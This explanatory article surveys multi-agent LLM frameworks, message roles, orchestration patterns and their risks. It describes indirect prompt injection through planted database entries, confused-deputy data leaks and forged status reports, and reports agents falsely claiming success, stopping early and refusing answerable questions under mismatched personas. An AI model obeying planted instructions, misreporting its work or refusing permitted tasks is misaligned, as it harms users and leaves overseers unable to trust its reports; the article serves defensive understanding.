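# Role-based multi-agent conversation frameworks, and the risks of agents that share context and use tools

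## Language-model agents that work by talking to each other

A multi-agent conversation framework is software for building teams of AI agents that work by exchanging messages. Each agent runs on a language model, a program that produces text in response to text, and has its own instructions and often its own tools. One agent may write code while another reviews it, or one may search a database while another emails the result to a colleague. The messages are mostly in ordinary language, which makes a team easy to build and its work easy to follow. It also means that agents can pass along a stranger's text in the same form as instructions from the team's owner.

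### From a model to an agent

A language model takes in text and returns text, both split into tokens (words or pieces of words). Chat models require their input in a particular format. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, describes valid input as a conversation, meaning a list of messages that each have some content and a label for the message's source. The model outputs the next message. Its context is all the text it has when it produces that output. Nothing is stored in the model between calls, so the application has to resend the history each time, and only a limited amount fits in the context. When a ChatGPT conversation exceeds that limit, the software shortens it, favouring the newest and most relevant parts, and the user may not know which parts are still in the context.

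To let a model do more than write text, the developer adds a list of tools to its context, with a description of each and the syntax for using it. A tool is a program that does something such as search the web, run code, query a database or send an email. The model uses a tool by writing a structured request, known as a tool call, which might contain the name of a search function and a search term. The application runs the function, adds the result to the context as a new message and runs the model again. The model may then make more tool calls before it marks its turn as finished.

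An agent is a language model in such a loop, with instructions, a context and usually tools, so that it can take several steps towards a goal. In July 2026 Microsoft described the software around the model as a "harness" that includes the loop, planning, memory, approvals and record-keeping. The model only writes requests, and ordinary software carries them out with whatever permissions the developer has granted. Some of these actions are hard to undo; OpenAI's examples are sending an email and deleting a file.

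### Two meanings of "role"

An agent's job role is its function in the team, such as planner, coder or reviewer. The developer usually assigns it in plain-language instructions at the start of the agent's context. A message role is a label on one piece of text in that context that indicates how much authority the text has.

OpenAI uses five message roles. System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from whoever built the application, and user messages from the person using it; assistant messages are the model's own earlier output, and tool messages hold what a program returned. If instructions clash, the system message overrides the developer's and the developer's overrides the user's. Assistant and tool messages have no authority by default, so the model should treat an instruction inside a web page or a database record as information, unless a message with more authority tells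 it otherwise. (Many frameworks have no separate developer label and put the developer's instructions in the system message.)

The application, not the model, sets these labels, and none of the five means "another agent". The definition of a user message is broad enough to include another agent's output, since it covers end users' input and also serves as "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model". When a planner agent passes a task to a coder agent, the developer has to give the planner's message one of the labels, and often chooses "user". The coder's context then contains text that was written by a program but carries the authority of a person.

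### The frameworks, from CAMEL to Microsoft Agent Framework

A framework supplies the loop, the labels and the message passing, which a developer could otherwise write by hand. With Microsoft's *AutoGen*, according to its launch post, the developer only has to define a set of agents with their capabilities and roles, and define how each agent replies when it receives a message from another.

This line of work began in 2023. CAMEL put two agents in conversation, one acting as a user who gives instructions and the other as an assistant who carries them out. ChatDev organized its agents as a small software company, and MetaGPT gave a similar company written procedures and had the agents hand each other structured documents. *AutoGen* (Wu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) has no fixed set of roles. It defines a "conversable agent" as an entity with a specific role that can send and receive messages,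 and such an agent can use a language model, human input, tools or any mixture of these. In the basic pairing, an assistant agent writes code and a "user proxy" agent either asks a human for input or runs the code, then replies with the result. The exchange continues automatically until a stopping condition is met.

One early application used three agents to answer questions about supply chains. A Commander took the question, a Writer produced the code, a Safeguard checked that the code was safe, and the Commander ran it. Microsoft, the developer, reported in a launch announcement that this cut the number of manual interactions by a factor of three to ten. That figure measures convenience and is little evidence of whether the answers were better.

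Toolkits for commercial use followed. CrewAI kept the crew of agents with roles and tasks, LangGraph has developers lay out the work as a graph of steps, and OpenAI's Agents SDK includes handoffs as a basic operation for passing a task from one agent to another. In 2025 and 2026, coding products such as Claude Code and Codex adopted the same pattern, in which a main agent gives parts of a job to sub-agents.

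In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) introduced a successor to AutoGen called Microsoft Agent Framework. It combines AutoGen's ways of coordinating agents with Semantic Kernel, an older Microsoft toolkit with connections to business software. Microsoft put both older projects into maintenance mode and, according to VentureBeat's *Microsoft retires AutoGen and debuts Agent Framework to unify and govern*, promised at the time to continue bug fixes and security patches. A later notice in Microsoft's *AutoGen* repository describes the project as "community managed" and directs new users to Agent Framework. Two of AutoGen's original creators, Chi Wang and Qingyun Wu, lead a separate branch, AG2, outside Microsoft, according to Atlan's *What Is AutoGen?*.

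Agent Framework, which reached version 1.0 in April 2026, kept five coordination patterns from AutoGen and Microsoft Research: agents working in sequence, agents working at the same time, handoff, group chat, and Magentic-One, in which a manager agent directs a set of specialists (Microsoft, 2026). The 2023 AutoGen is therefore no longer a current product, but much of its design is still in use.

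The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open protocol that links an agent to its tools. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* explains that a developer exposes data through an MCP server, and an AI application connects to that server as a client. In the specification released on July 28, 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026), each tool call is a self-contained request that carries the tool's name, its arguments and the client's identity, and the server no longer has to keep a session open between calls.

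Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025, connects agents, even across frameworks and companies. An agent publishes a "card" that lists its capabilities and how to reach it, and other agents can read the card and delegate tasks to that agent. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations back A2A and that it has joined the Agentic AI Foundation, which also houses MCP.

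### The applicant team

A team of agents inside one application needs neither protocol. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a three-agent team small enough to follow message by message. An orchestrator divides the task, chooses which agent acts next and combines the results. Its only tools are calls to the other two agents. A database agent can read job applicants' records, and a messaging agent can send Slack messages and emails.

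Suppose a manager asks the team to send Julie a summary of the applicants on Slack. A harmless run goes like this:

1. The manager's request reaches the orchestrator as a user message.
2. The orchestrator sends the database agent an instruction to retrieve the complete applicant information. The database agent treats whichever agent calls it as its user, so this instruction also arrives as a user message.
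3. The database agent calls its query tool and asks for every row of the applicants' table. The rows come back as a tool message.
4. The database agent returns the records. The orchestrator called it in the way one calls a tool, so the records arrive as tool output.
5. The orchestrator condenses the records and sends the messaging agent an instruction to pass this summary to Julie on Slack, with the summary attached. The whole text arrives as a user message.
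6. The messaging agent writes a short message and calls the Slack tool with Julie as the recipient. The message lists three (fictional) people: a machine-learning engineer with five years' experience, a backend engineer with four and a data scientist with six. A confirmation travels back up to the manager.

In the experiment, each agent's model wrote these steps in advance as a short program, as part of a security design called CaMeL. An ordinary team of agents can follow the same steps one model call at a time.

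The agents see very different amounts of this. The database agent's task does not mention Julie, and the messaging agent gets only the summary. Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) studied a similar team in *OMNI-LEAK*. They point out that, by design, only the orchestrator has a complete view, and each agent below it works without knowing that the others exist. This should limit the harm any one of them can do.

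The labels are less reassuring. At step 4 the applicants' details are tool output, which has no authority. At step 5 a summary of those details is part of a user message. The label changes because of how the team passes on its work, without anyone tampering with the data.

### Instructions from a stranger

Applicants write parts of their own records. If an applicant puts an instruction into a free-text field and an agent reading the record carries it out, this is an indirect prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions planted in content it reads, such as a web page, an email or a database entry. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instructions into the system as its user. An indirect attack requires no access to the agents, only a way to get text into something they will later read.

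Under OpenAI's rules, a model should ignore such an instruction because it arrives in a tool message. But the rules describe how OpenAI trains its models to behave, and the company acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully follow them. A message role is a signal to the model and, unlike a file permission, does not block anything.

File permissions do not solve the problem either, because an agent can become what computer security has long called a confused deputy, a program with legitimate powers that someone without those powers tricks into using them on their behalf. Naik and colleagues built a team of agents that shows how this happens. Its database has a public table and a private one, and the database agent can open the private table only when the current user has the right to see it. An attacker without that right cannot get the private data by asking for it, so the attacker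 plants instructions in the public table. When a privileged employee later asks an innocent question that touches the planted entry, the agent is running with the employee's rights and can fetch the private data if it follows those instructions. Every access check passes because the checks verify only whose session it is, not where the instructions came from.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

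Groups of agents can also go wrong with no attacker involved. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, sort these failures by what the agents' goals are and by whether anyone wants them to cooperate:

- Miscoordination: the agents have the same goal and still fail to act together. A database agent that fetches last year's applicants, because the orchestrator's instruction left out the year, would be a case.
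- Conflict: the agents have different goals and end with an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them at no cost to the others. An employer's agent and an applicant's agent might fail to agree on a salary that would have suited both sides.
- Collusion: the agents cooperate where they should not, as when the pricing programs of competing firms keep prices high at the customers' expense.

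When a team of agents has a single owner, the main risk is miscoordination. Hammond and colleagues think one owner running several agents on a joint task is perhaps the most likely way for agents to share a goal in practice. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, which have drivers move right for an ambulance, and another on Indian conventions, under which drivers in the experiment moved left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. The models are old and the researchers deliberately trained them to have incompatible habits, so the failure rate is weak evidence about current teams. But the experiment shows that agents with a shared goal can fail together even when each is competent by the standards of its own training.

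Agents that can talk to each other can address miscoordination by having one announce a plan and the rest follow it, which is roughly how an orchestrator works. According to the report, better communication should generally reduce miscoordination, but agents must still recognise when they need to coordinate, and on what.

The other two categories, collusion and conflict, have some relevance to a team with one owner. If the Safeguard in the supply-chain example approved whatever the Writer produced without checking it, the two would be cooperating where the owner needed them not to, which fits the report's broad definition of collusion. Conflict becomes a realistic possibility once a protocol such as A2A connects the team to agents that work for somebody else.

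Hammond and colleagues treat failures that come from agents' vulnerabilities, such as obeying a planted instruction, separately from the other three kinds of failure. They place them under multi-agent security, one of the "risk factors" that can lead to the others. A planted instruction could make the three agents in the applicant team send the records to a stranger even if they shared their owner's goal exactly.

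## How an agent is given a role, and what the role changes

To add a reviewer to a team, a developer writes a short configuration. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code includes one for a sub-agent that reviews code. Its description is "Expert code reviewer. Use proactively after code changes." A two-sentence system prompt tells the model that it is a senior reviewer and should focus on quality, security and best practices. The configuration then lists four tools and names a model. Other frameworks use different field names, but the parts of a job role are much the same:

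| Part of the role | What it does | What holds the agent to it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Tells the agent its function and how to go about it | The model's tendency to follow instructions |
| Description | Tells other agents when to call this one | The calling model's judgement |
| Tools | Determine which actions the agent can request | The software, which runs only the tools on the list |
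| Model | Affects ability, speed and cost | The software |
| Rules for replying | Set the form of the answer, such as a calendar entry with fixed fields | The model, if the rule is only in the prompt; the software, if it checks the format |

### Instructions and permissions

The last column matters most for security. A model can fail to follow a role written as an instruction, and other text in its context can override that instruction. A role enforced as a permission limits what the agent can do regardless of what the model outputs, so a reviewer with no means of sending email cannot send one.

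Most real roles combine instructions in a prompt with limits set in code. The documentation for OpenAI's Agents SDK describes a triage agent that can hand a customer to a booking agent or a refund agent. The developer lists the allowed recipients in code, and the prompt explains which kind of question goes to which agent. The triage agent could send a refund request to the booking agent by mistake, but it could not hand the customer to an agent missing from the list.

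The job title can also mislead the developer. According to Anthropic, a Claude Code sub-agent inherits all the main agent's tools if its configuration leaves out the list of tools, so a "reviewer" may be able to edit the code it reviews. Even the four-tool reviewer above can change or delete files unless a separate rule prevents it. Three of its tools read and search files, but the fourth runs shell commands.

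Wu and colleagues saw the difference between an instruction and an enforced rule when they had agents play chess. In the full version, a separate board agent checked each move and sent illegal ones back. When they removed the board agent and instead told the players to make sure all moves were legal, illegal moves disrupted the game.

Permissions alone do not stop an agent from becoming a confused deputy, however.

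### CAMEL's script for two agents

CAMEL relied on instructions for almost everything. In 2023 Li, Hammoud and colleagues, in *CAMEL*, set out to replace the person who normally steers a chatbot through a task with a second model. A human supplies only a rough idea and two job roles. In their main example the idea is a trading bot for the stock market, the "AI user" is a stock trader and the "AI assistant" is a Python programmer. The run goes like this:

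1. A third agent, the task specifier, makes the idea concrete: a bot that looks for positive or negative comments about a stock on social media and trades on the result.
2. The software gives the AI user and the AI assistant a system message each, with both roles, the task and the rules of the conversation.
3. The AI user reads the conversation so far and gives one instruction, such as to install the necessary Python libraries.
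4. The AI assistant reads the same history and the new instruction, and replies with a solution.
5. The software adds both messages to the history. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the AI user outputs a fixed marker meaning that the task is done.

Each agent's system message is written as if its partner were speaking. The assistant's message includes the lines "Never flip roles! Never instruct me!" The assistant must begin each answer with the word "Solution" and end by asking for the next request, which keeps the conversation moving. The AI user may give only one instruction at a time, in a fixed format. The two agents then prompt each other, and no human needs to write anything.

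Li and colleagues used gpt-3.5-turbo to generate 25,000 such conversations, from 50 assistant roles, 50 user roles and ten tasks for each pairing. They recorded four recurring failures:

- Role flipping: the assistant starts giving instructions and the user follows them.
- Repeated instructions: the assistant restates what the user asked for and does not do it.
- Flake replies: the assistant promises to act ("I will...") and produces nothing.
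- Endless loops: the agents go on thanking each other or saying goodbye. Some of them acknowledged that they were stuck and still could not stop.

The prompt could not prevent these failures, so the researchers added rules outside it. For example, the conversation ended if the assistant gave the user an instruction, or once it reached 40 messages.

People who compared answers to 100 tasks preferred CAMEL's in 76.3% of 453 votes and a single answer from gpt-3.5-turbo in 10.4%. This is weaker evidence for role-playing than it appears, because CAMEL had a whole conversation to draw on, and GPT-4, a stronger model, condensed that conversation into the answer people judged. Wu and colleagues tried CAMEL on their own problems and found that it failed on most of them, mainly because its agents could not run code or use other tools.

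### Documents in MetaGPT, pairs in ChatDev

Hong, Zhuge and colleagues (2023) removed most of the conversation between agents in *MetaGPT* because they saw idle chatter as a source of errors. They worried that in free conversation a message would change a little each time an agent passed it on, as in the game of telephone. Their simulated software company has five roles, each with a name, profile, goal, constraints and suitable tools. The product manager can search the web, for example, and the engineer can run code. A written procedure sets the order of work. The product manager writes a requirements document, and the architect turns it into a list of files, data structures and interfaces. The project manager then divides up the work, the engineer writes the code and the quality-assurance engineer writes tests. Each role posts its output to a shared message pool in a set format.

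MetaGPT tested the value of its roles on two tasks. An engineer working alone produced code that scored 1 out of 4 for how well it ran and needed ten manual corrections. Adding a product manager, an architect and a project manager raised the score to 4 and reduced the corrections to 2.5, while the cost rose from $0.92 to $1.39. Two tasks make a very small sample, and each added role also brought its own planning step, so the gain may have come from having a written plan rather than from dividing the work among roles.

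*ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) keeps the conversation but confines it to pairs of agents. It divides the work into three phases, design, coding and testing, which are split into five subtasks. In each subtask, one agent, such as a reviewer, gives instructions and another, such as a programmer, carries them out. The two talk for at most ten rounds, and only their solution passes to the next phase.

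ChatDev borrowed its opening prompts from CAMEL but departed from CAMEL on one point. Li and colleagues had warned that an assistant should not ask questions, since this could lead to role flipping. Qian and colleagues had the assistant ask on purpose when an instruction was vague, for instance to get the exact name of a software library. Without these questions, their overall quality score fell from 0.395 to 0.309. (The score multiplies how complete the software is, whether it runs and how well it matches the request.)

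Deleting the roles from the system prompts hurt performance more than any other change. The quality score fell to 0.221, and the share of programs that ran fell from 88% to 58%. But the roles included specific instructions that a developer could also give to an agent with no job title, so the drop isn't strong evidence for roles themselves. For example, the programmer's role included an instruction to prefer graphical interfaces, and without it the programmer wrote only command-line programs. The reviewer's comments stayed general without the instruction to look carefully for bugs.

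Each paper reports that its own system beat the other, so the two papers do not settle whether documents or dialogue work better. Hong and colleagues tested both systems on seven tasks and scored MetaGPT 3.75 out of 4 and ChatDev 2.25 on whether their code ran. Qian and colleagues used a different set of tasks and found that 88% of ChatDev's programs ran, compared with 41% of MetaGPT's.

### A separate agent to check the code

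AutoGen's supply-chain team allows a cleaner comparison, because only the division of labour changed. Wu and colleagues tested two versions on 100 coding tasks, half of them safe and half unsafe. In one version, a single agent wrote the code and checked its safety. In the other, the Writer wrote the code and the Safeguard checked it.

They measured the result with F1, which combines two rates. Precision is the share of flagged items that really are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe items that the checker flags. The formula is

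F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

so a high score requires both to be high. Suppose that a checker flags 40 of the 100 tasks and is right about 30 of them. Its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.6 (30 of the 50 unsafe tasks) and its F1 is about 0.67. A checker that flagged all 100 would also score 0.67, so a middling F1 can hide very different behaviour.

The separate Safeguard raised F1 by 8% with GPT-4 and by 35% with GPT-3.5-turbo. These results are from 2023, and developers have long since replaced both models. The smaller gain with the stronger model suggests that the split partly made up for the model's weakness. If so, it may help less today, but two models are weak evidence of a trend. Wu and colleagues also attribute the gain to the agents' separate memories, which they think prevent shortcuts.

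OpenAI's *Agent definitions* recommends starting with one focused agent and adding others only for separate ownership or for different instructions, tools or approval policies. It does not list a new job title as a reason to add an agent.

### Do expert personas help?

Many role prompts begin by telling the model that it is an expert. Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Playing Pretend*, tested whether this makes answers more accurate. They gave six models 198 doctoral-level science questions and 300 questions on engineering, law and chemistry, and ran each question 25 times per prompt. On the science questions, no expert persona reliably beat a prompt without one, even when the expertise matched the subject. On the other set, only Gemini 2.0 Flash improved significantly with an expert persona, gaining about nine percentage points as an "engineering expert". Its successor, Gemini 2.5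 Flash, did not benefit, so the researchers suspect the gain was a quirk of the earlier model.

Telling a model that it was a layperson or a toddler, however, often lowered its accuracy. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was given an expert role in the wrong field, it refused to answer in more than ten of 25 attempts on average, usually on the grounds that it lacked the expertise. In a team, a narrowly worded role could make an agent refuse work it can do.

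These models are now more than a year old, but there is no obvious reason to expect newer ones to depend more on a title. Lennart Meincke, who co-wrote the study, told Knowledge at Wharton that people first assumed personas would help a lot, "but it matters less today".

However, *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) reports that long expert personas improved answers in five of the eight categories of MT-Bench, a test of open-ended chat. The largest gains were in extracting information (0.65 points) and in science and technology (0.60). The same personas lowered the coding score by 0.65 points, which matters for frameworks whose typical agent is a "senior engineer". Every persona version tested also reduced accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The paper's explanation is that extra instructions can interfere with knowledge the model acquired in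 its initial training.

The persona studies and ChatDev's result are compatible. An expert label does not give the model knowledge it lacks, but a role prompt can change what the model pays attention to and the form of its answer. For a code reviewer, a list of things to check probably helps more than the word "senior".

### Staying in role over a long conversation

Role flipping continued after CAMEL. *Under the Surface* (2024) found that it rarely occurred in the first six messages of simulated conversations. Conversations with a flip averaged 20.1 messages, compared with 14.4 for the whole dataset. Part of that difference is expected, since longer conversations give agents more chances to flip. The rate of flipping also differed by up to tenfold between assigned occupations.

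In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) studied a related failure in more recent models, called echoing, in which an agent drops its own role and takes on its partner's. They paired customer agents with seller agents to book hotel rooms, buy cars and procure supplies, and gave each agent its own goals and private information. In one conversation, the customer's agent began to talk like the hotel and proposed a package, which the hotel's agent accepted.

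Across more than 2,500 conversations, the rate of echoing ranged from 5% to 70% depending on the model and the setting. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate was 64–73% in every kind of sale, and GPT-5's was 2–10%. Echoing began at about the eighth turn on average. Models that reasoned before answering had only a slightly lower rate than those that did not (32.8% against 37.7%), and more reasoning effort made no difference. Explicitly telling the customer's agent that it represented only the customer did not eliminate echoing.

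Deal completion, the usual measure of success, would not have revealed any of this. About 93% of the conversations ended in a completed deal, and the researchers looked for echoing only in those. They used GPT-4o to detect it, and its labels matched human reviewers' about 91% of the time.

The most effective remedy was requiring each agent to start its reply by filling in a field naming its own role, which reduced echoing to about 9%. That figure probably overstates the benefit somewhat, because the test left out the Gemini 2.5 models, including the one that echoed most. The researchers also tried reminding agents of their identity every few turns, but this led to disordered conversations.

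The cause of echoing is less clear. *SPASM* (2026) hypothesizes that when two agents work from one shared transcript, a model may treat its partner's words as its own, although the same sentence should mean different things to each agent depending on who wrote it. Each agent may then respond to the other's small lapses, which grow over the conversation. The paper proposes rewriting the history for each agent so that it always distinguishes "self" from "partner". A shared transcript cannot be the whole explanation, however, because the agents studied by Shekkizhar and colleagues each kept their own version of the history and still echoed.

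It is uncertain how far this applies to a team of agents with one owner. The sellers and customers had partly opposed interests, and echoing was generally rarer in the fourth setting, a medical consultation, where doctor and patient have more clearly unequal roles. But a reviewer that gradually adopts the programmer's view of the code would fail in much the same way, and the task would still count as complete.

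### One model in several jobs

A reviewer can stay in role and still miss an error because it runs on the same model as the programmer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The overlap was larger between models that shared a developer or base architecture. It was also larger between more accurate models, which may therefore be worse at catching each other's mistakes.

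Models from different companies also make correlated errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. However, forecasts exaggerate the overlap, because the study defines error as the predicted probability minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who gave every question a probability of roughly 50% would have almost perfectly correlated errors without sharing any particular misconception.

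Neither study tested copies of one model in different job roles. Such copies plausibly share even more of their errors, since only their context differs. This is consistent with the Safeguard result, because a second look by the same model can catch a slip the first agent made while working on something else, but is less likely to catch a mistake caused by an error in the model's knowledge. Using a different model for the reviewer should help somewhat.

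Running the code is a more independent check than reviewing it. Hong and colleagues found that early versions of MetaGPT missed errors during review, so they had the engineer agent write and run tests, trying again up to three times. The success rate rose by 4.2 percentage points on one coding benchmark and 5.4 on another. The check was still not fully independent, because the same model wrote the tests.

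## How the conversation runs: who speaks next and when it ends

After giving each agent a job role, a developer still has to decide the order in which the agents act and when they stop. A run's control flow is which agents and tools are called, and in what order. It depends partly on the topology, meaning which agents can message which others. In the applicant team, for example, the orchestrator can message both other agents, but the topology does not determine which one it calls first.

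### AutoGen's reply loop

Two AutoGen agents can talk without anything directing them. In the design by Wu and colleagues, each agent follows the same short procedure:

1. Receive a message from the other agent.
2. Stop if a termination condition holds.
3. Otherwise produce a reply by calling a model, running code, calling a tool or asking a person.
4. Send the reply back, which starts the other agent at step 1.

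The agent's configuration determines what happens at step 3. By default, the user proxy runs the assistant's code only when no person has typed a reply. If the code fails, the error goes back to the assistant, whose system prompt tells it to fix the problem and try again.

The same prompt tells the assistant to output an agreed stop word once all the work is done. The developer can also cap the number of automatic replies in code, much as CAMEL combined an end marker with a message limit. A cap is crude because it can cut off a conversation that was about to succeed.

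### Choosing a speaker in a group chat

With three or more agents, replying only to the sender leaves the others out. AutoGen's group chat adds a manager that repeatedly selects a speaker, collects its reply and broadcasts it to the other agents. All the agents then share one conversation, which takes more tokens to read as it grows.

The chat manager asks a model who should speak next. Wu and colleagues tried two prompts for this on 12 hand-written tasks, such as working out the profit from buying 200 Apple shares at the month's lowest price and selling them at its highest. One prompt framed the choice as a role-play. The other simply listed the roles, the conversation so far and the next speaker's task. The group consisted of a user proxy, an engineer, a critic and a code executor, and the researchers also ran the tasks with a plain two-agent chat. The table gives the results for GPT-3.5-turbo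 first and GPT-4 second:

| Set-up | Tasks solved (of 12) | Average model calls | Failures to terminate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 8 / 9 | 9.9 / 6.8 | 9 / 3 |
| Group chat, task-only prompt | 7 / 8 | 4 / 4 | 0 / 0 |
| Group chat, role-play prompt | 9 / 11 | 5.3 / 4.5 | 0 / 0 |

The role-play prompt did better with both models, but a lead of two or three tasks out of 12 could easily be chance. Wu and colleagues also say it needed fewer model calls, but their figures show that it needed fewer than the two-agent chat and more than the task-only prompt.

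The difference in termination is larger. With GPT-3.5-turbo, the two-agent chat solved eight tasks and failed to terminate on nine, so it must have failed to terminate on at least five of the tasks it solved.

### Magentic-One's two ledgers

AutoGen's chat manager picks speakers but keeps no plan. Fourney, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Magentic-One*, replaced it with an orchestrator that keeps two written records, a task ledger and a progress ledger. The orchestrator directs four agents: WebSurfer operates a browser, FileSurfer reads files, Coder writes programs and ComputerTerminal runs them. (ComputerTerminal is ordinary software with no language model.) A run goes like this:

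1. The orchestrator starts the task ledger by listing the facts it has, the facts to look up, the facts to work out and some educated guesses.
2. It reads the description of each agent and adds a plan in ordinary language that assigns steps to agents. The plan is a guide, and no agent has to follow it exactly.
3. It fills in the progress ledger by answering five questions. Is the request fully satisfied? Is the team repeating itself? Is it making progress? Which agent should go next? What instruction should that agent get?
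4. The chosen agent carries out the instruction and reports back, and the orchestrator returns to step 3.
5. Whenever the answers indicate a loop or a lack of progress, a stall counter goes up. In the experiments the orchestrator tolerated a count of two. Beyond that, it considers what went wrong, updates the task ledger, writes a new plan and clears the agents' contexts before going back to step 3.
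6. The run ends when the orchestrator judges the request satisfied, or when it reaches a limit on time or attempts. The orchestrator then reviews the transcript and gives an answer or its best guess.

To test the design, Fourney and colleagues replaced the orchestrator with AutoGen's simple speaker selection. Performance fell by 31% on GAIA, a set of questions that require browsing, reading files and writing code. This is good evidence for the orchestrator as a whole but not for the ledgers in particular, because the replacement also lacked a plan, loop detection and explicit instructions to the agents.

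Even with the ledgers, the most common fault in the logs was agents repeating unproductive actions, such as the same failed web search. The next most common was marking a task complete without enough checking. These results date from 2024, when the team ran mainly on GPT-4o, which also classified the faults. But they point to a limit of the design that applies whatever the model's age, because the stall counter rises only if the orchestrator recognises that the team is stuck.

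Magentic, the version in Microsoft Agent Framework, uses prompts from the 2024 paper. Developers can supply their own specialists, though Microsoft cautions that performance outside the original design is untested.

### Handoffs and agents called as tools

OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* advises developers to decide first which agent is responsible for answering the user. When a main agent calls specialists as tools, it gives each one a limited piece of work and writes the final answer itself. In a handoff, the specialist takes over the conversation.

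Microsoft's version of handoff has no orchestrator. The developer lists the permitted transfers, as with OpenAI's triage agent. The framework then gives each agent a tool for making these transfers, and the agents decide when to use it (Microsoft, 2026).

The applicant team from earlier calls its agents as tools. Here is the same request, a summary for Julie on Slack, with one model call per row:

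| Call | Agents called as tools | Handoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Orchestrator calls the database agent | First agent hands over to the database agent |
| 2 | Database agent requests the query | Database agent requests the query |
| 3 | Database agent returns the records to the orchestrator | Database agent hands over to the messaging agent |
| 4 | Orchestrator writes a summary and calls the messaging agent | Messaging agent writes the summary and requests the Slack message |
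| 5 | Messaging agent requests the Slack message | Messaging agent tells the human manager that the summary is sent |
| 6 | Messaging agent reports to the orchestrator | |
| 7 | Orchestrator tells the human manager that the summary is sent | |

The two runs diverge at the third call. Handoffs save two calls because nothing has to go back through the orchestrator. LangChain, which develops LangGraph, finds the same pattern in a simpler example, where a request to buy coffee takes three calls with handoffs and four with sub-agents. Handoffs lose this advantage when parts of a job could run at the same time. To compare three programming languages, a main agent can run three sub-agents at once, whereas handoffs have to go through the languages in turn, which takes seven calls or more.

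A main agent can also change course more easily. If the summary needs a detail that the query left out, the main agent can call the database agent again. Under handoffs, the messaging agent can get that detail only if the developer has allowed a transfer back. But two agents that can transfer to each other can do so endlessly. Microsoft's *Use handoff orchestration* suggests avoiding handoffs where such loops, or excessive bouncing between agents, are hard to prevent.

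### Fixed orders and graphs

In a round robin, the agents speak in a set order and then start again. CAMEL is the smallest case, with two agents that alternate. MetaGPT also fixes the order in advance, through a written procedure.

A graph gives the developer more flexibility. Its nodes are steps, and its connections determine which step can follow which. A connection can be conditional, such as one that returns the code to the engineer if a test fails. A model may do the work inside a step, but ordinary code chooses the next one. This makes the run predictable and easy to test, but the graph can handle only the situations its developer foresaw.

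### Results and status reports

*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) distinguishes between data, the content that agents produce, and metadata, the information that guides the run, such as status reports, error messages and progress updates. When the database agent returns three applicants' records, the records are data, and a note that the query succeeded is metadata.

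Metadata guides the run because it contains most of what an orchestrator needs to decide the next step. To choose between calling the messaging agent and repeating the query, the orchestrator needs to know whether the query worked, but it hardly needs to know which applicant has five years' experience. In Magentic-One, the first three questions in the progress ledger are all about metadata. A team that ignored metadata could not recover from errors.

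But an agent's status report is usually just more text from a model, and it can be wrong. In several of Triedman and colleagues' experiments with CrewAI, the coding agent recognised that some code was malicious and wrote warnings into it. The agent nevertheless reported success without passing on the warnings, and the orchestrator had the code run. (An attacker can also forge such reports.)

What a false report of success does depends on the form of control. The last column below follows from how each form works, not from an experiment comparing all six:

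| Form of control | Who chooses the next agent | Based on | Effect of a false "success" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | The developer, in advance | The expected course of the work | The order is unchanged, but the next agent may build on missing work |
| Speaker selection | A model | The conversation so far | The model may pass over the agent that could fix the problem |
| Orchestrator with ledgers | The orchestrator | The ledgers and the conversation | The orchestrator may record progress, so the stall counter does not rise |
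| Handoffs | The agent in control | The conversation and the permitted transfers | The next agent inherits the claim, with no orchestrator to check it |
| Agents called as tools | The main agent | What the other agents return | The main agent may repeat the claim to the user without having seen the work |
| Fixed graph | Code | Conditions set by the developer | The run takes the wrong branch if the condition relies on the agent's own report |

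A fixed speaking order is not enough to protect against forged reports. No report can change the order, but the agents still read each other's reports and act on them. In tests by Triedman and colleagues, forged reports worked about as often on AutoGen's round robin as on its teams with an orchestrator.

A better safeguard is to base the decision on something software has measured. A graph can check the exit code of a test, or Slack's confirmation that it accepted the message, instead of relying on the agent's account of either. This is harder when success is a matter of judgement, such as whether a summary is fair to the applicants.

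### Endless loops, early stopping and repeated work

Wu and colleagues tested their agents on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. The assistant often acted as if it had taken an object when it had only found it, then got stuck in a loop, repeating an action that could not work. They added a third agent that gave common-sense reminders at the start and whenever the assistant produced the same action three times in a row. With GPT-3.5-turbo, average success rose from 54% to 69% across 134 tasks. The researchers had written the reminders after studying failed attempts, so the gain reflects well-chosen hints at least as much as loop detection.

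Checking for identical actions takes little compute but misses an agent that repeats a mistake in different words. Magentic-One's orchestrator can detect that kind of repetition but can also misjudge it, so developers add hard limits. The example in Microsoft's current documentation allows ten rounds, three consecutive stalls before a new plan, and two resets. These limits bound the cost of a run, but a run that hits one may leave the task unfinished, so the application should tell the user when this happens.

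Limits of this kind don't prevent a run from stopping too early. In *A harness for every task* (2026), two Anthropic engineers describe Claude declaring a job done after partial progress, for example after 35 of the 50 items in a security review. They say the risk grows the longer Claude works on a complex task in one context. They are reporting practical experience and give no failure rates.

Their remedy is to give separate agents small, focused tasks and let a program keep track of them. If there are 50 items, the program can start one agent per item and count the results. If the number of items is unknown, it can keep starting agents until a round finds nothing new. The second rule is weaker, because a careless search can also find nothing new even when items remain.

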